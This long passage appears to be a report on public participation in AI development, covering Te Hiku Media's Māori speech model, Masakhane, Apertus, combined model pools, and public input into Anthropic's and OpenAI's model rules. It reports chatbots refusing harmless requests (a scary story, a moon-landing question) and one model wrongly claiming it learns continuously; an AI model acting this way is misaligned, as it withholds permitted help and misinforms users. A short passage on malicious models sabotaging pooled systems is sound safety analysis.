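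In other respects, mathematicians are unusual. Ten days after the medallists published their declaration, OpenAI cited it when announcing the advisory group. Few illustrators or typesetters could get that kind of response from an open letter. Mathematicians can also check many of a lab's claims, as they did in August, whereas an artist usually cannot establish what a model learned from a particular picture. Even with these advantages, OpenAI only consulted them, and Arnstein's ladder places consultation below the rungs where people have real power. Less prominent trades can probably expect no more unless they have the support of a union, a law or a court.

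The most eminent mathematicians may not represent even their own field. Tao regretted that the medallists had no time for a consultation like the one behind the Leiden Declaration, and Hairer accepts that the advisory group's nine members are not a representative sample. A professor with a permanent post can worry mainly about understanding, while a doctoral student whose thesis problem appears among the 722 manuscripts also has to worry about finding a job. The Harvard report addresses this difference by putting students and early-career researchers among its priorities.

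The gap is wider for people in other trades. The medallists' declaration raises attribution and plagiarism, but makes no demands about pay or permission to train on people's work. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator would need representatives who understood the illustration market and could bargain over it. The illustrator could still use the mathematicians' main argument, that people who practise a craft should help decide what counts as success in it.

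## Māori speech recognition and other models built outside the large companies

Mathematicians could tell OpenAI what they valued in a proof, but OpenAI still decided what its models were for. A community that builds its own model can decide that itself. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition model, which turns spoken words into text. Five local tribes own the station collectively.

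### How 2,500 people recorded their language

From 1867, New Zealand law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and some teachers beat pupils who spoke te reo Māori, the Māori language. Later, many Māori families moved to cities. Within a generation, the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12%, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

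Te Hiku had broadcast in te reo since 1990 and had thousands of hours of recordings, including some of elders who grew up when almost everyone around them spoke the language. It wanted to put interviews online with transcripts so that learners could look up each expression, but few people knew te reo well enough to transcribe a native speaker. Software could do the work only if it was first trained on transcribed speech, which Te Hiku lacked.

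Many learners could read a sentence aloud but could not write down what an elder said. Te Hiku therefore chose sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to record them. Because each recording came with its text, no one had to transcribe it. Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings, and contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams.

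In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, an average of 80 each, for a total of 310 hours. The prize encouraged people to take part, as did their trust in Te Hiku. Te Mihinga Komene, a teacher who recorded 4,000 phrases, said Te Hiku had promised that it would look after the recordings and that the speakers would still own them.

### A better score and a worse model

Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt open-source software from the Mozilla Foundation, and its first model was 86% accurate. Developers usually measure such models by their word error rate:

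word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the model gets wrong, *D* the number it leaves out, *I* the number it adds, and *N* the number the speaker said. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The 27% does not fit with the first model's 86% accuracy, probably because the two figures come from different tests. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, put accuracy at 92% and said the tools were better for te reo than those of the big technology companies. For speech that mixes Māori and English, accuracy is 82%.

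Leoni and colleagues, who work at Te Hiku, also describe a model that was still not good enough despite its lower error rate. The error rate fell when the engineers fixed a problem that had made an earlier version lose text whenever one speaker took over from another. But the new model had stopped recognising the "h" that native speakers in the far north often use for "wh". It turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless phrase *haka mua*.

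The error rate counts this as two ordinary mistakes, one wrong word and one extra word. To the tribes that own Te Hiku, it meant that their radio station's software could no longer recognise their elders' speech. The language specialists refused to release the model. They were less concerned that the model also confused *ko* and *kua* at the start of a sentence, because either could be grammatical.

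The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had taught the model to write "h" wherever the sound occurred. The team then added about 90 hours of recordings with regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between Māori and English. The fault disappeared and the error rate fell further.

Two or three language specialists work with three or four engineers on these decisions, and no model is released until the specialists are satisfied. None of the artists, writers or mathematicians who dealt with the labs obtained this power over releases. The specialists also used it on a point that the developers' usual measure could not detect, so the case supports the argument from tacit knowledge as well as the argument from entitlement.

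### Why Te Hiku turned down offers for the data

Te Hiku built its own website for its archive because YouTube's and Facebook's terms would have given those companies wide rights over the material. Later, companies such as the language-learning business Duolingo approached Māori speakers for data. Jones objected that people would be paying for lessons in a language that schools had beaten out of their families.

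Lionbridge, which collects speech data for technology companies, also looked for Māori speakers, and Te Hiku publicly objected. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technologist who admires Te Hiku's work, pointed out that Te Hiku had a conflict of interest, presumably because it was collecting the same kind of recordings. Te Hiku's objection could still be valid, but a speaker who wanted to be paid by Lionbridge might have disagreed.

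Te Hiku's data licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku explains that it cares for the recordings on behalf of the people they came from and does not own them. Anyone who wants to use them must ask, and Te Hiku gives access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to and pass any benefit back to Māori. It decided against publishing the data openly because large companies have the money and equipment to profit from it, while most Indigenous people do not.

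By 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether a court would enforce it. Refusing offers also protects only the recordings Te Hiku holds. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that this included 1,381 hours of te reo, more than four times what the competition had produced. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release on Te Hiku's behalf in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, but had no way to get the audio removed.

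Other institutions have accepted similar conditions voluntarily. In 2024 RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, gave Te Hiku access to archive recordings after talks with Māori tribes. Nobody may make money from the access, and Te Hiku may use only material that has already been broadcast, and only in agreed ways. The parties will also check whether the tools handle dialects better.

### Māori language technology in 2026

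Te Hiku's main project, Papa Reo, extends its tools to other languages. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the local language is related to te reo, used Te Hiku's data as a base and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. The New Zealand government gave Papa Reo $13 million, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*. In US dollars, that is less than OpenAI spent in an hour in the third quarter of 2026. The grant covers seven years from 2020 and is due to run out around 2027. Harley (2025) reports in *Teaching the machines to speak* that Jones would like a network of small computing centres owned by Indigenous communities.

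Te Hiku is no longer the only Māori organisation in the field. In May 2026 Te Kāhui Raraunga launched a storage network for tribes and other Māori groups. Te Ao Māori News' *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty* (2026) reports that the network encrypts the data and that only the group that stored them has the key. In November Taiuru presented a specification with 80 mandatory requirements for AI developers. It sorts Māori data into material that an AI system may use, material that developers may use only after consulting its guardians, and material so sacred that it must stay offline, according to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026). The specification is for Māori-owned companies that choose to adopt it, so it does not bind a lab in California.

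Large companies have also changed their approach. After a campaign in 2017 collected more than 67,000 Māori place names, Google told its partners that its voice software could not recognise the language (Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022)). In 2026 Google Maps introduced a voice that pronounces Māori names for cities and towns. Google developed it with the Māori Language Commission, a public body that is guardian of the word list for now (Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026)). The commission has authority over the list, but Google decides how the app uses it.

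Google also gave the University of Waikato money with no conditions, which helped a master's student build a voice that speaks a regional dialect. A New Zealand company then donated hosting and computing power for a year, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026). Gifts like these leave the community in control, but the hosting and computing will still need funding after the first year.

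### Masakhane and Apertus

Masakhane, a network of mostly African volunteers that started in 2019, involved speakers of far more languages. Its members built translation systems for more than 30 languages, along with data sets and tests, and some contributors had no formal training in research, as Elmqvist and colleagues note. Someone who spoke a language could collect text, run a prepared program on a free online computing service and judge the translations. Many of the first systems learned from publications by Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the few sources available in so many languages. A system trained on religious texts may translate a medical leaflet poorly, and native speakers who noticed this would need other texts to fix it.

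Contributors mostly chose their own languages and tasks, and the network published its work openly. A student in another country can easily build on that work, and a company can just as easily use it without asking. Te Hiku instead chose to restrict access to its tools, so they reach fewer people, but it can refuse uses it dislikes.

Apertus is a general language model, closer to ChatGPT than to either of these projects. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The developers published the weights, the training code and the methods used to assemble the data. They left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages,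 including copies made before the owners refused. This lets website owners keep their pages out of the training data, but gives no such control to writers whose work appears on somebody else's site.

The computing cost of Apertus is possible to estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 5.8 million hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost around $12 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

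| | Te Hiku Media | Masakhane | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | NZ$13 million over seven years for Papa Reo | Mostly volunteers' time and free computing | Roughly $12 million for computing, from public funds |
| Contributors | About 2,500 speakers in the first drive, and a small staff | Volunteers, some without formal training | Researchers at Swiss public institutions |
| Who decides | Te Hiku on behalf of five tribes, with a veto for language specialists | Contributors choose their own languages and tasks | The researchers, within Swiss law |
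| Use | Transcripts, pronunciation lessons, and other uses by permission | Translation research that anyone can build on | Chat services and other software, open to anyone |

Te Hiku and Masakhane show that people outside the labs can control a tool for one task. Apertus shows that a small, rich country can pay for a general model, but the Swiss public was no more directly involved in designing it than Americans were in designing ChatGPT. Voters could in principle change that, since they elect the governments that fund the universities.

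### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the age of foundation models*, Suresh and colleagues reviewed how developers had involved outsiders in foundation models, for example by asking people to rate answers or search for faults. They found that most of these efforts only consulted people, and they argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far the people affected can shape a model intended for almost every purpose.

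One cause is that companies control the models. A company answers to its shareholders, rarely has to pay for harm that customers do with its product, and may expose itself to criticism or regulation if it gives campaigners a role in its decisions. The other cause is that the models are general, while local knowledge is most useful when people know what a tool is for. A teacher knows a great deal about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but has no special knowledge of whether a model for the whole world should put respect before clarity.

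Apertus removes the first cause but not the second. Suresh and colleagues accept that a university, a government or an open-source group would also need some central body to run the training. Te Hiku's experience with English suggests that they are right about generality. When the team made its model more widely useful, the model got worse at one dialect, and the team noticed only because speakers of that dialect were on its staff. A team building a model for 1,000 languages cannot have specialists in every language who can veto the model's release.

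Elmqvist and colleagues concede that money is another obstacle, since some foundation models cost more than a billion dollars to train. Apertus cost $12 million, which suggests that a useful model can be cheaper than a leading one, but even that sum is far beyond a radio station's budget.

### A shared layer for each field

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the foundation model to get round the ceiling. The first, the "subfloor", serves a whole field such as medicine or journalism. A union, charity or local government would own it. The second, the "surface", is a particular tool used in a particular place.

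They illustrate this with software that listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the notes. A general model may misunderstand some accents, and a single clinic has too few recordings to correct it. Patients' organisations could pool speech from several communities, train a shared model on it and test for known dangers, such as bias in how doctors assess pain. Each clinic, with its patients, would then decide whether to use the tool. In journalism, a union could license its members' articles together, which would give writers more leverage than separate lawsuits.

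These cases are hypothetical, but Te Hiku has built something similar. It took speech software that others had designed, added its own data and rules, and let a Cook Islands researcher start from the result. The arrangement works well for decisions about behaviour and use, but less well for those about training data and purpose, because the shared model inherits whatever the foundation model learned. The owner of a closed foundation model could also change or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with Sora, so a union would be safer building on open weights such as those of Apertus.

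### Public money

Governments and charities can also pay for the underlying models. Current AI, a $400 million fund for AI in the public interest, launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI spent that much in less than two days in the third quarter of 2026. But the fund could pay for more than 30 training runs at the estimated computing cost of Apertus, so it is large enough to be useful to anyone not trying to match the leading labs.

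Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) responded to the launch by asking how the public would influence the fund. They want people's input to be directed at something specific it could change, such as a particular model or rule. Otherwise, public funding replaces a company's experts with a university's or a foundation's. That would reduce the commercial pressure on the model but give illustrators and typesetters no more influence than they had before.

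### Combining many people's models

Feng, Wang and colleagues tried a more technical solution in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (June 2026). They asked 236 researchers around the world to contribute language models they had already trained. They received 61 and kept the 32 that scored best in preliminary tests. These models averaged 5.32 billion weights, for a total of about 170 billion.

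The team tried 14 methods of combining them, which fall into three groups:

- **Choosing a model.** Software reads each question and sends it to the model most likely to answer well, or lets models take turns within one answer.
- **Exchanging text.** Several models answer, and then revise, judge or merge one another's answers.
- **Combining weights.** Software merges the models' weights or uses them to search for better ones. In the method called model swarms, each model's weights shift repeatedly towards the best settings that any of the models has found.

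On 15 tasks, the most successful systems beat the comparison models by up to 15.42% (95% confidence interval: 10.09% to 21.13%). They beat Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, by 17.15% on average. Performance rose by an average of 28.78% as the number of models grew from two to 32. But choosing among models often worked less well in a large pool, because the software had more chances to pick the wrong one. The three best methods trained the models further so that they adapted to one another.

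The gains could have come from more computing, so the team also compared pools of exactly eight models. Eight different models did 14.5% better than eight copies of the same one. This suggests that contributors with different aims add something that a single developer could not get by running its own model eight times. On a test of whether a model recognises the values at stake in a situation, model swarms scored 77.3%, while the large single models scored between 53.7% and 56.3%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.5%.

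The comparison models date from about 2024, so the experiment does not show that such a system could compete with the best models of 2026. Some of the methods also cost more to run than one large model. The contributors had less influence than the word "participation" suggests. They all came from academic laboratories and took part by agreeing to the use of an existing model. Feng and colleagues assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they state that they did not create collective governance.

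Most of the contributors' models were built on a few foundation models that others had trained, so the contributors shaped the specialised skills but not the data used to train the underlying models. For the methods that combine weights, the team had to train copies of Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate each contribution.

Contributors did gain one power that authors and illustrators lack, because they can withdraw a model and the operator can reassemble the system from the remaining ones without repeating the original training. If contributors organised, they could make their consent depend on how the operator used the system. This would work only while their models were hard to replace, and small research models usually are not.

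### Which of these models could be dangerous?

Supporters of expert control object that if more people can build AI, more people can build something harmful. This objection has little force against Te Hiku, because a speech recogniser cannot design a poison or break into a network. Someone could use it to monitor Māori conversations, but Te Hiku's licence is partly meant to prevent that. Masakhane's translation systems might help a fraudster write to victims in Yoruba, but also help a bank warn its Yoruba-speaking customers. In both cases the danger is small, and the people most exposed to it helped build the tool.

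Apertus is a harder case because it is a general model and nobody can recall its weights. But it was well behind the leading models when its developers published it, and anyone with bad intentions could already download stronger ones from companies, so it added little to the existing danger. The objection would apply fully if a government published the weights of a publicly funded model that matched the best private ones. The government would not have to publish them, though. A state laboratory could keep the weights as closely guarded as OpenAI's and let hospitals and schools use the model through a controlled service.

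Combining models creates new ways to sabotage a system. When Feng and colleagues put two malicious models into a pool of eight, a method that chose one model for each question lost up to 73% of its accuracy. With a loss that large, a system that had answered 60% of questions correctly would fall to about 16%. Methods that drew on the whole pool were not damaged as badly. Someone could also take over the methods that choose one model by contributing many copies of the same model, much as a person with many false identities could take over an online vote.

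The second weakness is that testing each model separately doesn't show what they can do together. The best combinations solved more than 15% of the problems that none of their models could solve alone. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the models complemented one another, but a combination could also do a dangerous task that none of its models could do alone. An inspector who had found all 32 models harmless would still have to test the combination, and test it again whenever someone added a model. If the models were open, anyone could also combine them privately, so the most reckless user would decide whether a dangerous combination was built, as in the unilateralist's curse. The danger is slight in this experiment because its small models were far less capable than the leading systems of 2026. It would grow if contributors started from stronger open models. A central operator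 who could refuse contributions would then be a safeguard as well as a limit on participation.

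## Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

Most people will never build their own model, as Te Hiku Media did, but they could help write the rules for a company's model. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to guide AI. They had about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution and then trained a chatbot on it. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's summary of the experiment, said that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models and that the public had little chance to weigh in. OpenAI consulted a similar number of people about its own rules in 2025.

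### How 1,002 Americans drafted a constitution

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), but it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public.

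The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own.

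The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. The researchers kept the statements that both groups supported, merged those that repeated one another and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

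In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, an AI model replaces some of the human raters and picks the reply that better fits a principle. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the original training data and the human ratings used to make both models helpful, so any difference between them should come from the rules.

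### Whom the selection rule favours

The team chose statements by a score called group-aware consensus. For two groups, A and B, it is:

score = (share of A that agrees) × (share of B that agrees)

Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B agree with a statement. It scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, twice as much. The size of the groups doesn't affect the score. If group A contained 80% of the participants, 76% of all participants would support the first statement and only 60% the second, so an ordinary vote would rank the first higher.

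Neither statement would have got into the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The team counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, so the cut-off reflected the length of that constitution rather than any theory of consent. At that cut-off, a statement needed the support of about 85% of both groups, or 72.3% of one if the other was unanimous. Either group could therefore block a statement if a little over a quarter of its members did not agree. A "pass" had the same effect as a "disagree", which put statements about unfamiliar subjects at a disadvantage.

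The rule therefore favours statements that hardly anybody objects to, and it gives the smaller group as much power as the larger one. The rejected statements included one that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and one that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Leaving out both avoided imposing one side's politics on the other, but it also left the constitution without guidance on a conflict that a chatbot will face.

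A minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5% of the people in each of two groups would be harmed by a statement and vote against it, while everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 and passes easily. People outside the sample have no protection. One of the researchers' starting statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives, but none of the public's 75 principles resembles it. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies.

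Chance probably also decided whether a few statements near the cut-off got in. The 275 statements averaged at most about 139 votes each, or about 70 from each group if the two groups were equal in size. With 70 votes, a result of 85% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### What the public's rules changed

The researchers counted roughly 50% overlap between the ideas in the public's constitution and those in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and access for people with disabilities. Its principles mostly described good behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's more often described bad behaviour to avoid. It had no equivalent of Anthropic's rules against giving the impression of medical authority or saying things unsuitable for children.

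| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |

The ratings come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. They use the Elo scale, with an existing Claude model set at 0. The 22-point gap in harmlessness is just large enough to be statistically significant, although the paper's summary calls the two models equivalent. The gap is still small, since raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's rules about 53% of the time.

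The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test, including age, race and religion. The test asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, and a biased model relies on a stereotype. The improvement was relatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on disability may explain this. The emphasis on objectivity may also have made the model more likely to answer that it could not tell.

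On another test, the public's model gave answers two to three percentage points *less* like those of Americans, whatever their politics, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. People can hold strong views and still not want a chatbot to express them, so a survey of the public's opinions would have been a poor guide to the rules people wanted.

Individual replies show the rules' effects more clearly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer, while the public's model explained at length why scientists are sure it happened. When they asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously, while the other model correctly explained that its knowledge came from its initial training. The public had voted for a principle about learning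 from mistakes, which seems to have made the model describe itself incorrectly, even though several other principles required truthful answers.

The public's constitution also included a rule to choose the response that was "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on it apologised and refused, while Anthropic's model wrote one. It takes some knowledge of fiction to see what such a rule would prevent, even if nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should not be frightening. A horror writer could have warned the public, much as comedians could explain what a refused monologue meant for their work.

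### OpenAI's worldwide survey

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. All had to be able to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language.

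Each participant looked at five to 20 requests to a chatbot on which reasonable people might differ, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. The researchers did not ask them to write rules. An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

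The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matched people's views. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how GPT-5 interpreted the rules. If so, the model's judgments might have matched participants' judgments partly because of that training rather than the Model Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through OpenAI's internal reviews. The researchers sometimes did this better than the automated method. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to notice an indirect hint of suicide, which the automated method missed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both describe what happened to three of the proposals:

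| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic or politician, unless it is manipulative | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI already intended to allow it, but wanted more research and safeguards first |

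OpenAI adopted clearer wording for something it already permitted, and it agreed in principle with the participants about erotica. Many participants disagreed with the company about tailored political content, and OpenAI kept its own position. The participants' power was advisory, and OpenAI had said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

OpenAI was probably still right to refuse. A leaflet aimed at young farmers may be useful to the person who asks for it and harm nobody, but a campaign could use the same ability to send a different message to every voter. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to think about that risk. OpenAI also explained its refusal, which neither it nor Google did for the artists who tested their tools.

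*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) lists the participants' criteria for a good reply, about 15,000 of them across 986 requests. The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

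They tested the criteria on new replies, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new people. When one reply met the criteria better than another, individuals preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore capture only part of what any one person wants, but they let outsiders see why a crowd preferred a reply and check whether OpenAI has drawn fair conclusions.

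According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes to the Spec since 2024 have come from public feedback, including surveys, complaints and published criticism. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text, a stage at which the public has no vote.

### Who wrote Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic used at least one idea from its experiment in a product. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, its technical report mentioned a new principle on respect for disability rights, which came from the public's constitution. A group of ordinary Americans had changed a widely used chatbot, though the company chose which of the 75 principles to adopt.

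In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, followed by Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Askell is in charge of shaping Claude's character and that outside experts helped in areas where AI poses higher risks.

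The Decoder reported that Anthropic sought comments from specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements. Two are Catholic clergy, one a bishop with a background in moral theology and the other a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics.

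The acknowledgements list colleagues and external reviewers but mention no survey or vote. Public input therefore played no visible part. It may have had some indirect influence, since Askell had helped to train and evaluate the models in the 2023 experiment and Kaplan had advised on it, so both knew what the public had asked for. Anthropic consulted outsiders this time too, but chose them for their expertise.

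The change of format made a public vote harder to use. A popular statement fits easily into a list of one-sentence principles, but the new constitution is more than 35,000 tokens of connected argument, so anyone adding a sentence from Polis must decide how it affects the rest. Anthropic also had a technical reason for the change. Askell and colleagues worry that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. If a model always recommends professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, it may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. This worry gave them reason to avoid rules like the "least scary" principle.

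Even so, a company could consult the public about a document like this by showing people how Claude handles particular situations, as OpenAI did with its rankings, and asking where it goes wrong. Anthropic expects to revise the constitution, so it will have opportunities to do this, but it has made no promise about whom it will ask. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to commit to asking at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. A similar commitment could also cover the public, whom he does not include in this minimum.

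### Why companies seldom ask

Interviews with AI companies' staff shortly before the experiment help to explain why such projects are rare. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. They found some of them through their own contacts and chose others for their known interest in the subject, so the interviewees were probably more sympathetic to public participation than most of their colleagues.

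They thought participation could make AI more beneficial to society, but described five obstacles. Participation takes a lot of money and staff time. Teams work on it separately, so what one learns may never reach another. Staff worry about exploiting the people they consult. Companies gain nothing by being open about it. And staff struggle to know whom to ask or what to ask about when a system has no clear setting or purpose. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting projects gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

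The later projects overcame some of these obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their data, which suggests that a company can see some advantage in openness, if only for its reputation. OpenAI gave its participants a clear context by showing them actual replies. Paying participants need not cost much either. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Anthropic's raters earned, half an hour from each of 1,002 people would cost about $7,800. Most of the expense was presumably the work of researchers, who sorted and merged statements by hand and trained and tested two models.

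Even so, neither company requires itself to consult the public regularly. Anthropic's 2026 constitution relied on experts. OpenAI calls its survey an early-stage experiment and has promised to invest in more of this work, but has not said how often it will do so or how much the answers will count. The finding about decision power has therefore held up better than the one about openness. The low price of consultation does not give a company a reason to commit to following the results, particularly if its competitors do not.

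### How far to trust the answers

Critics can object that the company chooses the questions. Anthropic and its partner wrote the starting statements and decided which contributions were relevant. OpenAI selected every request and reply that its participants saw. Neither company asked participants whether it should build a stronger model, whose work it should train on or when it should release the result. Huang and colleagues recognise that their method does not cover such decisions and might distract from them. Presenting this kind of exercise as public control of AI would be participation washing.

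On Polis, participants could raise subjects of their own, and the 275 statements that remained after moderation far outnumbered the researchers' 21. But the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do it. By 2026, models worked as agents that could operate other software and send messages, so whether one should report a crime had become a practical question. Although the researchers' reason was sound in 2023, the removal meant that the public never answered that question. Independent moderators could reduce this problem, as could a rule that the company must reply to popular proposals it considers impossible.

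Participants also saw little of what their choices would lead to. The Americans voted alone, without discussing the statements, and nobody showed them a model that followed their rules and asked whether they still wanted those rules. OpenAI's participants could approve of erotica without considering how to keep it from children, and the company did not go back to ask them about its final proposals. One remedy is to hold panels that hear evidence and deliberate, face to face or online. A cheaper one would be to train a trial model, let participants use it for a week and then hold a second vote, in which they might have rejected the "least scary" rule.

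Experts cannot foresee every consequence either. A chatbot following rules written by Anthropic's own staff would not say whether people had landed on the moon. Comparing it with a chatbot that followed the public's constitution revealed the problem, which is a good argument for letting the public write a constitution even if a company keeps the final decision.

A harder problem is that most people can be wrong, or unfair to a minority. Supporters of public input can reply that the selection rule required broad agreement, and that the results do not seem unfair to minorities. The public's rules made a model less biased on every measure in the test. For a request to OpenAI's chatbot from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, the crowd's main criteria were that the chatbot should warn about the legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the advantages of women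 in leadership and not encourage job advertisements aimed only at men.

Both exercises, however, filtered the public's input. Anthropic's researchers removed hateful statements before the vote, and OpenAI's staff used AI models to clean and condense the criteria. Some limit is probably necessary, since no vote should be able to make a chatbot help with a murder. But whoever sets the limits decides which majority views count. OpenAI keeps that power by treating its highest-ranking rules as the hardest to change. An elected legislature could set the limits instead and leave a company and its users to settle the rest.

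## Citizens' panels on AI and proposals to give them power

The Americans who drafted rules for Anthropic's chatbot voted individually, whereas members of a citizens' panel discuss the issues together. Organisers choose a group of residents, usually by lot, who hear evidence, question experts, talk in small groups and then make recommendations. Meta, which owns Facebook, and the government of Taiwan have both run large panels on AI with help from the same laboratory at Stanford University. Unlike Meta's panel, Taiwan's advised a government that could write laws.

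### Meta's weekend with 1,545 people

Meta held its first forum on generative AI on 28 and 29 October 2023. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used Deliberative Polling, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject. Meta picked four countries where it has many users, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 members of its online panels there, and 1,545 of them, or roughly 9%, took part. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without discussing anything, so that the researchers could separate the forum's effect from other influences.

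Participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users, each with arguments for and against. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet members to talk. The groups also sent questions to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user (% opposed) | 43 → 57 | 49 → 62 | 36 → 47 | 36 → 52 |
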